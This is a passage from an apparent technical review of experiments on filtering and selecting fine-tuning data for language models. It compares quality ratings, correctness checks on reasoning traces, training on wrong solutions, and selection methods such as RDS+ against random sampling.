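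The low-scoring sets were selected by usefulness score, so they do not show how training only on examples that fail the six checks would affect a model. Iskander and colleagues tested those checks on 50 hand-labeled examples from each dataset. In ToolBench, 89% of the examples the checks rejected were bad (precision), and the checks rejected 95% of the bad examples (recall). In ToolAlpaca, precision was 74% and recall was 90%.

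High recall means a low false acceptance rate, here 5% and 10%, but it does not measure false rejections. Together with the reported accuracy, the recall figures imply that the checks rejected five of the six to nine good ToolBench examples and nine of the 21 good ToolAlpaca examples.

The checks found a fault in 84% of ToolBench's examples, but enough remained after those were discarded to train a student model that beat the one trained on the full set by 7 points. In ToolAlpaca, the checks found faults in 45% of examples, and the student models trained on filtered data did about as well as the one trained on everything.

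Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DataMan*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on 30 billion tokens of text with a single overall rating from 1 to 5. From the lowest rating to the highest, the models' average scores on ten tests were 38.4, 43.4, 44.6, 47.9 and 49.1. A model trained on a random sample scored 44.9, or 46.8 with 50% more text. Text rated 1 was clearly worse than random text, and text rated 3 was about equal to it.

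Accuracy tracked rating more consistently here than in any of the other experiments. But the text came mostly from websites, books and code repositories, and the models were trained from scratch. A student model that already has broad knowledge might be less affected by the quality of a few thousand fine-tuning examples.

Bad examples are not always at the bottom of a ranking. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks synthetic pairs of conversations by how difficult they are for existing judges and trains new judges on different bands of the ranking. Human auditors found wrong or ambiguous labels mainly among the most difficult pairs. A judge trained on the easiest band scored more than twice as high as one trained on the hardest. The experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of wrong labels. A rater that keeps hard examples because they are instructive also has to distinguish them from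 mislabeled ones.

### Answers made bad on purpose

Low-rated examples are a mixture of wrong answers, thin answers and good answers that the rater misjudged. Researchers can measure the harm from answers that are certainly bad by writing such answers deliberately. Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *Instruct-SkillMix* with 2,000 synthetic examples, each requiring a random pair of skills, such as critical thinking and knowledge of literature.

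They replaced 20% of the answers with either one-paragraph answers or long ones that were deliberately sloppy and unhelpful. They tested this on two versions of the dataset, one using a list of skills that GPT-4 Turbo had derived from Alpaca's examples and the other using a list it had made up from scratch. The student was a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. The table shows how often a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's, corrected for length.

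| Training set | Skills from Alpaca | Skills from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2,000 examples | 31.6% | 36.2% |
| 20% of answers short | 23.9% | 31.6% |
| 20% of answers poor | 0.8% | 24.6% |

If a student gave poor answers to a fifth of the test questions and lost all of those comparisons, its win rate would fall by a fifth, to about 25% and 29%. The actual drops were larger, and with the Alpaca-derived skills the student almost never won. Kaur and colleagues suggest that better data partly protects a student from bad examples, but say this needs further study.

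The student whose score collapsed to 0.8% seems to have declined less on other tests. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores each answer, it fell from 7.04 to 5.01 out of 10. On a third test, WildBench, the two students trained on poor answers have the same reported score, −47.50, which may be a copying error.

A fifth of the pairs in the 10,000-pair example are also bad, but an ordinary unfiltered set like that one won't necessarily do similar damage. The poor answers in this experiment all came from a prompt that asked for them, so they shared a style that a student could learn to imitate. Ordinary mistakes vary from one example to the next, and the rest of a flawed answer may be sound. The checks found faults in more than four fifths of ToolBench's examples, yet the student trained on the full set still handled 45% of the requests.

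Training on short answers also lowered the win rate, though nothing was deliberately wrong with them. With the Alpaca-derived skills, shortening a fifth of the training answers reduced the average length of the student model's answers from 2,817 characters to 1,746. Some of the apparent effect of quality in judged tests may therefore be an effect of length.

### Bins of four simple measures

Length also proved important in a study that used no judge to sort its data. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested four measures that a program can calculate for each example:

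- total length;
- response ratio, the number of tokens in the response divided by the number in the prompt;
- semantic density, which is higher when the response uses rarer words;
- alignment, the similarity in meaning between prompt and response.

For each measure, they sorted the examples and split them into low, middle and high bins with about the same number of tokens. They then trained a separate student on each bin, using two base models and two datasets, Natural Instructions and FLAN, for a total of 48 training runs. The main outcome was perplexity on held-out examples. Perplexity is lower when the student assigns a higher probability to the reference answers.

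Response ratio was the most consistent predictor. Its high bin gave lower perplexity than its other bins across the models and datasets. Alignment worked well on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN its middle bin did better than its high bin.

The distribution of high-ratio examples across the alignment bins helps explain this reversal. On Natural Instructions, 49% of them were in the high-alignment bin, but on FLAN 49% were in the middle one. When Necula and colleagues removed the high-ratio examples from FLAN and re-sorted the rest by alignment, the middle bin lost its advantage. Removing the high-alignment examples instead made little difference to the results for response ratio. Alignment seems to have worked partly because it happened to select examples with long responses.

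A high response ratio may help simply because it gives the student more answer text to learn from. In FLAN's high-ratio bin, the median prompt has 44 tokens and the median answer has 24.5. In the other two bins, the median prompt has 113.5 tokens and the median answer has 3, and many answers are a single word, such as "positive" for the tone of a review. The bins are equal in total tokens, so the high-ratio bin contains something like 14 times as many answer tokens.

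The study is only indirect evidence about filters for synthetic data, because its examples came from collections of existing language tasks, not from a generator, and its measures are not judge ratings. Each result comes from one random seed and a 10% sample of the training data. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the students' answers to 100 held-out examples per comparison, and those grades separated the bins poorly, so lower perplexity may not mean noticeably better answers.

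### Rewriting low-scoring examples

If many low-rated examples are thin rather than wrong, a developer might improve them instead of discarding them. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 300,932 instructions in five public datasets, some written by people and some by models. They had GPT-4o mini rate these for rarity, complexity and informativeness, then corrected the scores with the neighbor method of Pang and colleagues. The low-scoring set contains 123,786 examples with scores of 0 to 2 and excludes code, tables and other material that rewriting could damage.

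The method groups similar examples, picks representatives and has GPT-4o mini combine them into new ones. A checking step then looks for lost information, unclear questions, missing context and missing answers, and each fault triggers an instruction for fixing it. After at most three versions, a similar cycle revises the answer. This produced 54,888 new examples.

The table shows average scores on five benchmarks for students based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

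| Training set | Examples | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 46.1 | 46.5 |
| Low-scoring set | 123,786 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Random part of the low-scoring set | 54,888 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| High-scoring set | 131,247 | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| Everything | 300,932 | 48.7 | 56.8 |
| Rewritten examples | 54,888 | 52.2 | 57.4 |

Both models averaged more than 4 points lower after training on the low-scoring originals than on the high-scoring ones. The low-scoring originals still raised Llama's average by 5.3 points over no fine-tuning. Mistral's average hardly changed because large losses on two benchmarks canceled gains on three. Its MMLU score, for example, dropped from 59.7 to 47.5, while its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 30.4 to 43.7.

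Rewriting added 6.5 points for Mistral and 5.6 for Llama compared with training on the originals. Part of that gain may come from using fewer examples, because training on a random 54,888 of the originals also worked better than training on all of them. But the rewritten examples beat this random sample by 3.9 and 2.7 points. Using GPT-4o mini does not explain the gain by itself either. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the examples one at a time, the averages were only 46.1 for Mistral and 52.7 for Llama, and when it combined them without the checks and repairs, they were 45.6 and 51.9.

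The rewritten set's lead over the high-scoring and full sets is less secure because it depends on TruthfulQA. On the other four benchmarks, Mistral averaged 53.1 with the high-scoring set and 52.9 with the rewritten set, and Llama averaged 60.8 with the full set and 59.9 with the rewritten set. Scores also varied widely between training runs. Two Mistral students trained on the full set with different random seeds differed by about 15 points on MMLU, enough to move the five-benchmark average by 3 points. Most of the other results come from a single run.

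Yang and colleagues warn that rewriting may have changed the mix of tasks and subjects as well as the quality of the examples. Their audit gives another reason to doubt that correctness explains the gain. When they compared 30 of the new examples with the originals, only 18 had faithful and consistent answers, and only 14 met all five criteria.

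## Experiments that keep or remove wrong solutions in reasoning data

Most of the ratings discussed so far combine correctness with detail, length and style. Mathematics and programming let researchers study correctness separately, because a program can check the final answer or run the code. The training examples are reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to an answer. Commonly, a generator attempts each problem several times and the developer discards every trace that ends in a wrong answer. A good answer checker lets very few wrong answers through, so if wrong solutions harm the models trained on them, the benefit of filtering should be easy to see.

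### Students trained only on wrong solutions

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran the most direct test. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems, and a checking program marked 22,222 traces correct and 25,778 incorrect. They then trained separate student models on the correct and incorrect traces, using four models and two training losses. The standard loss for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave that token. The alternative, −*p*, puts less weight on tokens to which the student gave a low probability.

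The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Student | Before fine-tuning | Correct traces, −log *p* | Incorrect traces, −log *p* | Correct traces, −*p* | Incorrect traces, −*p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 30.7% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 44.1% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
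| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 29.6% | 29.0% |

The team calculated that students trained only on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and 94.7% of their improvement. Students trained on correct traces still did better in seven of the eight comparisons, and the average difference was 0.9 points, so correct traces seem to be slightly better training data.

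The result held when Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with traces from a different generator, with much longer traces, and with science questions. The largest gap on the mathematics tests was 2.1 points, in a 4B student trained on the long traces. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the two kinds of student differed by about a point on average.

However, the incorrect set also contains harder problems, because a problem that the generator rarely solves contributes many incorrect traces and few correct ones. It is also 16% larger. Either difference could offset some of the harm from wrong answers. Some traces in the incorrect set are probably right, because answer checkers reject correct answers too. Huang and colleagues measured an average rejection rate of 14% for such programs. At that rate, about 3,600 of the 25,778 traces would be correct.

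Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, came closer to a matched comparison. They sampled 64 solutions per problem and, where possible, picked one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem. On the competition problems in MATH, a Gemma 2 student with 2 billion parameters scored higher after training on a larger model's wrong solutions than on the dataset's correct human-written solutions. In at least one comparison, training on the wrong solutions also produced a higher score than training on the larger model's correct ones. The paper reports each student's best test score during training, which favors runs whose scores fluctuate.

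In the same study, correctness mattered a great deal on Countdown, a task in which the player must combine given numbers to reach a target. The untrained students could hardly do this. After training on 7,131 solutions of either kind, they scored as follows.

| Student | Wrong solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18% | 34% |

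The students learned only about half as much from wrong solutions. The task may explain why. To make 22 from 3, 5 and 7, the arithmetic is easy, and the hard part is trying combinations until one fits. A solution that settles on 3 × 7 + 5, which is 26, demonstrates stopping too early. By contrast, a long algebra solution with one slip still demonstrates most of what the student has to do.

### Adding wrong solutions to correct ones

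Developers will keep their correct traces, so the practical choice is whether to add incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues found that adding five times as many incorrect traces to a set of 512 correct ones raised the 1.7B student's average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%. The same student reached 26.5% with all 22,222 correct traces and the standard loss. The benefit of adding incorrect traces shrank as the number of correct ones grew towards 5,120, the largest set they tried.

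Longer training may account for part of this gain. Every student went through its data 15 times in batches of 128, so the 512 correct traces gave about 60 updates and the mixed set about 360. Training on only the correct traces for 360 updates would show how much the wrong traces contribute.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, compared filtered and unfiltered traces while teaching reasoning models to think more briefly. For each of 1,000 training problems, they kept only as much of the model's reasoning as a simpler model needed to find the answer, or all of it if the simpler model always failed. Only 421 of the traces had correct answers. A student trained on all 1,000 traces scored 50.0% on AIME25, the 2025 AIME competition, compared with 43.3% for one trained on only the 421 correct ones. On HMMT25, another competition, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%.

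The unfiltered set is more than twice as large as the filtered one, and no student in the paper was trained on 421 random traces to control for size. The closest comparison uses a different student, tested on the 2024 AIME. Cutting its training set from 1,000 to 500 problems lowered accuracy only from 52.5% to 50.0%, so size alone may not explain the gap.

Chance might explain the reported effect of filtering. Each competition has 30 problems, and every score in this comparison is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests a single attempt per problem. If so, the gap is two problems on AIME25 and six on HMMT25. The paper's main results average 16 attempts per problem. They give 59.4% on AIME25 and 32.7% on HMMT25 for what appears to be the same student model and the same full training set. The HMMT25 score therefore differs by about 20 points between the two evaluations, as much as the reported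 effect of filtering.

The training was meant to shorten answers, which also limits what the AIME25 result can show. Both students scored below the original model's 73.3%, so the comparison measures how much ability a model keeps when its answers are shortened. That may depend on different traces than learning to reason in the first place.

### OpenThoughts and the larger comparisons

*Open Thoughts*, a project to build public training data for reasoning models, provides better-controlled evidence. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on the steps of its data pipeline. To test answer filters, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied each filter and trained a 7B student model on 31,600 of the answers that passed. For the baseline, they trained on a random half of the answers. The table gives the results for mathematics data, with averages over the three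 mathematics tests and over all eight tests in mathematics, code and science.

| Answers used | Number | Mathematics tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63,200 | 65.6 | 41.9 |
| Random | 31,600 | 64.8 | 41.6 |
| Shortest | 31,600 | 63.7 | 41.1 |
| Without non-English answers | 31,600 | 63.1 | 41.1 |
| Verified by a GPT model | 31,600 | 61.4 | 40.0 |
| Without long paragraphs | 31,600 | 64.5 | 38.0 |

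The student trained on verified answers scored 3.4 points lower on the mathematics tests and 1.6 points lower overall than the student trained on randomly selected ones, although it did slightly better on science. Both students trained on the same number of examples, so the loss of examples can't explain the difference. Doubling the number of answers also added only 0.3 points. Unless the difference is due to chance in training, something about the selection must have made the verified set less useful.

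On the other subjects, the best filters did not check correctness. For code, the best filter was a simple classifier that separated DeepSeek-R1's answers from those of GPT-4o mini. For science, it kept the longest answers. Even these filters did only about as well as using every answer, so Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final pipeline.

They also tested model-written unit tests as a filter for code. GPT-4o mini wrote a test for each Python answer, and they kept only the answers that passed. A student model trained on 16,000 filtered examples scored lower than one trained on 16,000 random examples on all three programming benchmarks (36.0 against 38.5, 9.4 against 10.7, and 10.4 against 13.5). Because model-written tests can be wrong, this result is weak evidence about filtering with reliable tests.

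An earlier dataset from the project, OpenThoughts-114K, did use verification. In an appendix, the team trained students of two sizes with and without it.

| Student | Training data | Code | Mathematics | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Verified | 21.8 | 62.0 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| 7B | Unverified | 24.2 | 64.6 | 46.9 | 45.0 |
| 32B | Verified | 45.8 | 83.7 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| 32B | Unverified | 43.8 | 81.4 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

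Verification lowered the small student's average by 3.1 points and raised the large one's by 2.4, and in both cases all three subjects moved in the same direction. This is possibly because a stronger model can already lay out a long solution, so it gains more from correct content, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The reported standard errors, 0.3 to 0.6 for the averages, come from repeated testing and do not cover variation between training runs. The unverified set is also larger, because it includes the traces that verification removes.

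The choice of checker made a bigger difference than the choice between verified and unverified data. A language model that compared the answers passed 114,000 examples, while Math-Verify, a rule-based program, passed only 83,000. Student models trained on the larger set scored 44.0% on AIME25 and 89.0% on 500 problems from MATH, compared with 22.7% and 82.2% for those trained on the smaller set. Math-Verify probably discarded thousands of good solutions, given how often such programs reject correct answers. It is still surprising that losing a quarter of the data would halve the AIME25 score, which is based on only 30 problems.

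When Guha and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B as the generator, the student's average on the mathematics tests rose from 64.8 to 71.6, twice the gap between random and verified answers. QwQ-32B was the weaker of the two models on several benchmarks, so a generator's own accuracy does not reliably predict how much its answers will improve a student.

### Where removing bad solutions helped

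Filtering has helped more on proofs, where the argument itself is the answer. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write proofs for olympiad problems. DeepSeek-Math-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model, generated about 7,500 proofs for 4,300 problems. Training on 4,300 correct proofs, one per problem, gave a higher final score on IMO-ProofBench, a test of olympiad-level proofs, than training on all 7,500. The team used the resulting model as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

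The smaller set removes both incorrect proofs and repeated problems. A third set with one random proof per problem would separate the effects of these two changes. If the 7,500 proofs cover 4,300 problems and the filtered set has 4,300 correct proofs of different problems, then practically no problem dropped out, so the filter removed bad solutions without making the problem set easier.

In a second study on proofs, most problems did drop out. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, had a 30B model attempt 2,500 competition problems, about half or more of which required proofs. It solved 768 without help. For the rest, the team tried to repair the model's attempts as it wrote them. A second model, the tutor, compared each attempt with a reference solution. When an attempt stalled, a program cut it back to the last useful paragraph, inserted a hint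 the tutor had written using the solution, and let the first model continue. This produced 1,362 more traces.

The same 4B student then trained on each of five sets. The table gives its accuracy on 90 AIME problems and its results on 1,440 attempts at olympiad proofs, graded from 0 to 7.

| Training set | Traces | AIME | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided attempts | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
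| Correct unaided attempts | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| Correct and repaired attempts | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| The same, minus faulty traces | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| Also minus excessive hints | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

Discarding the 1,732 failed attempts left AIME accuracy almost unchanged and slightly improved the proofs, even though it removed more than two thirds of the student's data. This contrasts with the results of Yu and colleagues, perhaps because a student learns less from an attempt at an olympiad problem that stalls or repeats itself than from an ordinary solution with a small mistake.

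Removing 121 faulty traces from the repaired set had a larger effect, raising AIME accuracy by 2.9 points and the number of proofs scoring at least 6 from 25 to 41, although the mean proof score fell. In 98 of these traces, an automatic step that shortened long reasoning had damaged the text, and in 18 the reasoning had continued into the final solution. Most of the removed traces did not have wrong answers.

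Another 219 traces contained the strongest hints without any progress. When Mahdavi and colleagues removed those too, the student finished 927 proofs before the program cut it off, up from 820. They had predicted which aspect of performance each filter would improve before testing it, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The 2.9-point AIME gain from filtering warrants some caution. It amounts to 21 of 720 answers, and the study did not test whether removing 121 random traces would have a similar effect. Compared with the student trained on unaided attempts, the estimated AIME gain is 3.9 points with the filter (95% interval 1.0 to 6.9) and 1.0 without it (−2.4 to 4.3). These intervals overlap and reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test problems.

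### Do filters discard the hard problems?

One explanation for the poor record of correctness filters is that they remove difficult problems along with wrong answers. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a generator makes one attempt at each of 1,000 problems. Half are easy and it solves 90% of those, and half are hard and it solves 10%. The filter keeps 450 easy problems and 50 hard ones, so the share of hard problems falls from 50% to 10%. In general, if *h* is the share of hard problems and *s* and *t* are the generator's success rates on hard and easy ones, the share after filtering is

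*hs* / (*hs* + (1 − *h*)*t*).

More attempts per problem do not change this ratio if the developer keeps every correct trace, but they do if the developer keeps only one per problem. With 16 independent attempts, the chance of solving a hard problem at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The filtered set then contains about 407 hard problems and nearly all 500 easy ones, which brings the hard share back up to 45%. *QED-Nano*'s filter works this way, which may be one reason it worked.

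Some evidence suggests that losing hard problems matters. Guha and colleagues found that selecting questions by difficulty, or by the length of a model's response to them, was among the most useful steps in their pipeline. Compared with choosing questions at random, the best method improved the average score by about 4% for mathematics data and 6% for code data. A correctness filter instead favors easier questions. Fan and colleagues report that keeping only correct traces removed long, exploratory attempts at difficult problems.

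Other results, however, suggest that the difficulty and variety of the problems don't matter much. Yu and colleagues picked problems that an 8B or 14B student could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts, which left 444 problems for the 8B student and 643 for the 14B. They sampled enough traces per problem to match the size of their main training set. Students trained on these easy problems improved about as much as students trained on 3,000 random ones. In the study of hinted traces, discarding most of the hard problems did no measurable harm. Training on 500 problems with 128 attempts each also worked as well as training on 16,000 with four each.

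The two groups of results may be compatible if hard problems help mainly because their solutions are longer. In that case, removing the longest traces could lower accuracy, while keeping only easy problems would do little harm when all the traces are fairly short. Yu and colleagues' main traces average 1,337 tokens. When they used traces averaging 9,062 tokens, in which the generator backtracks and tries alternatives, a 14B student's accuracy with the standard loss rose from 47.5% to 56.1%. None of these experiments varies length and difficulty separately, so this explanation is a guess.

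Accuracy rose when the student received hinted, repaired solutions to hard problems in place of the faulty traces, so hard problems may be worth keeping only if their solutions make progress. However, the tutor was a much stronger model than the student, and its hints may have contributed as much to the gain as the problems did.

### What a wrong solution still teaches

Another explanation is that most of a wrong trace is correct. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the task is to multiply 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × ⋯ × 2008/2004. Each denominator cancels the numerator before it, which leaves 2008/4, or 502. In the wrong trace, the pattern, the rewritten factors and the cancellation are all correct, but the count starts at 2 instead of 1, which gives 503/2. A student model that imitates this trace still learns a sound method, along with the counting error.

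The position of an error matters less than it might seem, because the steps after it can still be valid. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) examined 601 wrong traces from a model in training and found that early errors typically carry through to the end. In one example, an error in the starting index affects everything after it, but each later step still follows from the one before and correctly demonstrates how to cancel terms, even though the numbers are wrong.

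Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, which found that models tolerate large amounts of local error, such as a single miscalculation, but are very sensitive to even small amounts of error that corrupts the logic of all later steps. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their generator was competent and that many of its wrong traces were nearly correct, so their result applies to small errors. A weaker generator might produce wrong traces that are much less useful. Outside mathematics, Kaur and colleagues found that deliberately poor answers did severe damage when they made up only a fifth of the data.

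A correctness filter rejects a 1,300-token solution with one error in the last line just as it rejects a solution that never made sense.

### Learning the form of reasoning

Yu and colleagues propose a more general explanation, that students mostly learn how to reason in an organized way and gain little new knowledge from the traces. Several of their results support this, most strikingly the science experiment. A 4B student trained on correct science traces averaged 44.6% on the mathematics tests, about the same as a student trained on correct mathematics traces, which averaged 42.8%. The improvement evidently did not come from anything specific to mathematics.

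The students could also solve many of the problems before fine-tuning. Qwen3 4B solved 62.8% of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts, although its average success rate per attempt was only 19.1%. Training on correct traces with the standard loss raised the per-attempt rate to 42.8%, but raised the share of problems solved at least once only to 69.6%. With incorrect traces, the figures were 43.2% and 69.5%. In both cases, the student mainly became more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

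Part of that reliability may simply be finishing an answer in the expected format. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks that mostly offer two or three choices, the same model scored 8.5% before fine-tuning, far below what guessing would give, so it must often have failed to produce a usable answer. A model learns format as well from traces with wrong conclusions as from traces with right ones.

Students that start with better habits should then gain less from wrong traces. The results for the 32B student in *Open Thoughts* are consistent with this, as are those of the hinted-trace study, whose student had already been trained to follow instructions. But the 7B student in *Open Thoughts* had also been trained this way and still did better without verification, so prior training cannot be the whole explanation.

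If students copy form, faults of form should be especially harmful, and two studies suggest that they are. The 121 traces that Mahdavi and colleagues removed were mostly defective in form. Training on long proofs led *QED-Nano*'s student to often write hundreds of thousands of tokens, even though the training data capped proofs at 45,000. This happened especially when its proof was failing, and it repeated itself until it ran out of space. Qu and colleagues conclude that the student often imitated the appearance of long proofs without learning the structured reasoning behind them. A filter that checks only the final answer misses both kinds of fault unless they also make the answer wrong.

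### Why factual answers may be different

These results do not carry over directly to questions about facts. A slip in a mathematics trace might affect 50 of 1,337 tokens, leaving more than 95% of the text useful for training. But in the sentence "The notice period is ninety days," the information is in one word. If the correct figure is thirty, the student model can learn nothing about the notice period from the rest of the sentence.

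The tests also differ. A mathematics test uses new problems, so a wrong answer that the student model memorized in training never comes up again. A test on a law or a technical manual covers the same rules as the training questions, so a memorized error directly lowers the model's score.

Yu and colleagues tested their students on the training problems. The 4B student's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training with the standard loss on only incorrect solutions to those problems. This was possible because the student could work out answers using methods it had partly learned from those solutions. It could not work out a notice period that way. If it had not learned the correct figure before fine-tuning, it would have only the wrong one from its training data.

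The science experiment does not settle the matter either, because its student models trained on wrong answers to science questions but were not tested on the same facts. Yu and colleagues describe the benefit as learning to organize existing knowledge, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model on new documents wants to add knowledge the model lacks.

Many question-answer pairs fall between these two cases. In the German law pipeline, a level 3 answer must state what a clause provides and then apply it to a dead tenant's valuables. The student may still learn how to approach such a case from a clumsy application, but it learns the wrong law if the answer misstates the clause. For such data, it would make sense to check the stated facts strictly against the source and judge the reasoning built on them more leniently.

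## Comparisons of rating-based selection with random selection

Most of the experiments so far test one filter, often in a setup its developers chose. Several teams have instead rerun many selection methods under the same conditions and compared each with random samples of the same size. Only some of these methods rate quality; others choose examples that a model predicts poorly, that differ from one another, or that resemble a target task.

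### Four methods on small pools

In October 2024, two papers questioned whether methods for selecting instructions work better than random choice. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested four methods on four pools of instructions. Models wrote two of the pools, Alpaca (52,000 examples) and Evol (196,000). Databricks employees wrote the 15,000 examples in Dolly, and the 88,000 in FLAN come from existing language tasks.

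Two of the methods use quality ratings. AlpaGasus keeps the examples that GPT-3.5 rates highest. DEITA uses a smaller model trained to imitate such ratings, and it skips examples that are too similar to those already chosen. The other two methods don't rate quality. Longest keeps the longest answers, and Cherry keeps examples with high instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which measures how little the question helps a model predict the answer:

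IFD = loss on the answer given the question / loss on the answer alone.

Diddee and Ippolito fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 selected examples. GPT-4 Turbo compared each resulting model with models trained on random samples, using 300 questions from AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers. Only DEITA beat random selection for every pool and budget, and its lead shrank by nearly 15% between 5,000 and 10,000 examples. Cherry was the best method on the Dolly pool with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Any two selections of 10,000 from a pool of 15,000 share at least 5,000 examples, so noise may explain much of that reversal.

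The ranking also depended on the test. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on a wider group of multiple-choice tests. Students trained on the full pools did best on LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognize the better of two answers.

The scores carried some information. Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples from the examples that no method had selected, and student models trained on these did worse than the other student models in most tests. The unselected examples are evidently of below-average value, but an ordinary random sample contains enough good examples to do about as well as a selected set.

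### Pools of up to a million examples

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024), published the same month, used much larger pools. It used OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million examples, most of them model-generated. It also used 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, in which people wrote the questions and ChatGPT wrote the answers.

The team left out methods that need an outside judge, such as AlpaGasus and DEITA, because of their cost. Of the methods tested, SelectIT is the closest to a quality rating. In SelectIT, a model rates each example from 1 to 5 under several wordings of the prompt, and an example scores higher if the model is confident in its rating and the rating changes little between wordings. LESS uses gradients to estimate how much an example would help on a validation set. Cross-entropy selection takes the examples that the model finds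 hardest to predict. To increase variety, DiverseEvol chooses examples far from those already selected, and ZIP chooses data that compresses poorly.

The table shows how far students trained on 10,000 selected examples scored above or below the mean of five students trained on random samples. Each score averages results on reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following.

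| Method | OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | WildChat, Qwen2 7B | WildChat, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectIT | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| IFD | −3.0 | −4.3 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| Cross-entropy | −4.1 | −5.4 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| LESS | −2.6 | −2.2 | −5.3 | +0.2 |
| DiverseEvol | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| ZIP | +0.7 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Full pool | +1.6 | +4.2 | +2.5 | +1.2 |

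No method scored above the random mean in all four settings, and SelectIT, the rating method, scored below it in all four. Scores for students trained on random selections differed by 1.0 to 2.4 points within a setting, so most of the positive margins could be due to chance.

Xia and colleagues found no selection method significantly better than random selection. However, their significance test appears to pool benchmarks whose scores range from about 35% to over 80%, which would hide a difference of a point or two. The results make large gains unlikely but don't rule out small ones. With 50,000 examples, DiverseEvol beat the mean for random selection by 2.5 points on OpenHermes with Qwen2. Some of the other results at that size are doubtful, because three of the Llama scores on WildChat are identical to those for 10,000 examples.

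### RDS+ and similarity to the target task

The largest comparison is *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its two pools, of 5.8 million and 4.8 million examples, contain all the data considered for the openly published training sets Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, respectively. Judging by the sources, models wrote the answers in about three quarters of each pool.

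This study is only indirect evidence about rating-based selection, because none of its methods uses a judge's quality ratings. Two of the methods compare examples by their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, from the models GTR and NV-Embed. The table gives average scores on seven tests for student models based on Llama 2 7B. The first two columns use a separate student trained for each test, and the last uses one student for all seven.

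| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Medium loss | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| NV-Embed similarity | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| GTR similarity | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
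| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

RDS+, the most successful method, selects examples that resemble the target task. It needs a small set of sample questions and answers for each test, from 8 for school mathematics (GSM8K) to 500 for reading comprehension (SQuAD). A language model reads every example in the pool and every sample. For each token, it produces a vector *hᵢ* in its last layer, and RDS+ combines these into one vector for the whole text:

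embedding = Σ *wᵢhᵢ*, with *wᵢ* = *i* / (1 + 2 + … + *L*),

where *L* is the number of tokens. In a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens count more because the model has read more of the text by the time it reaches them.

RDS+ then measures the cosine similarity between each pool example and each sample. It cycles through the samples, each time adding the most similar example not yet chosen for that sample, until the set is full. When selecting for several tests at once, it cycles through the tests instead. Averaging the similarities across tests lowered the score from 50.9 to 47.9, because GSM8K's similarities are generally higher and dominate the average.

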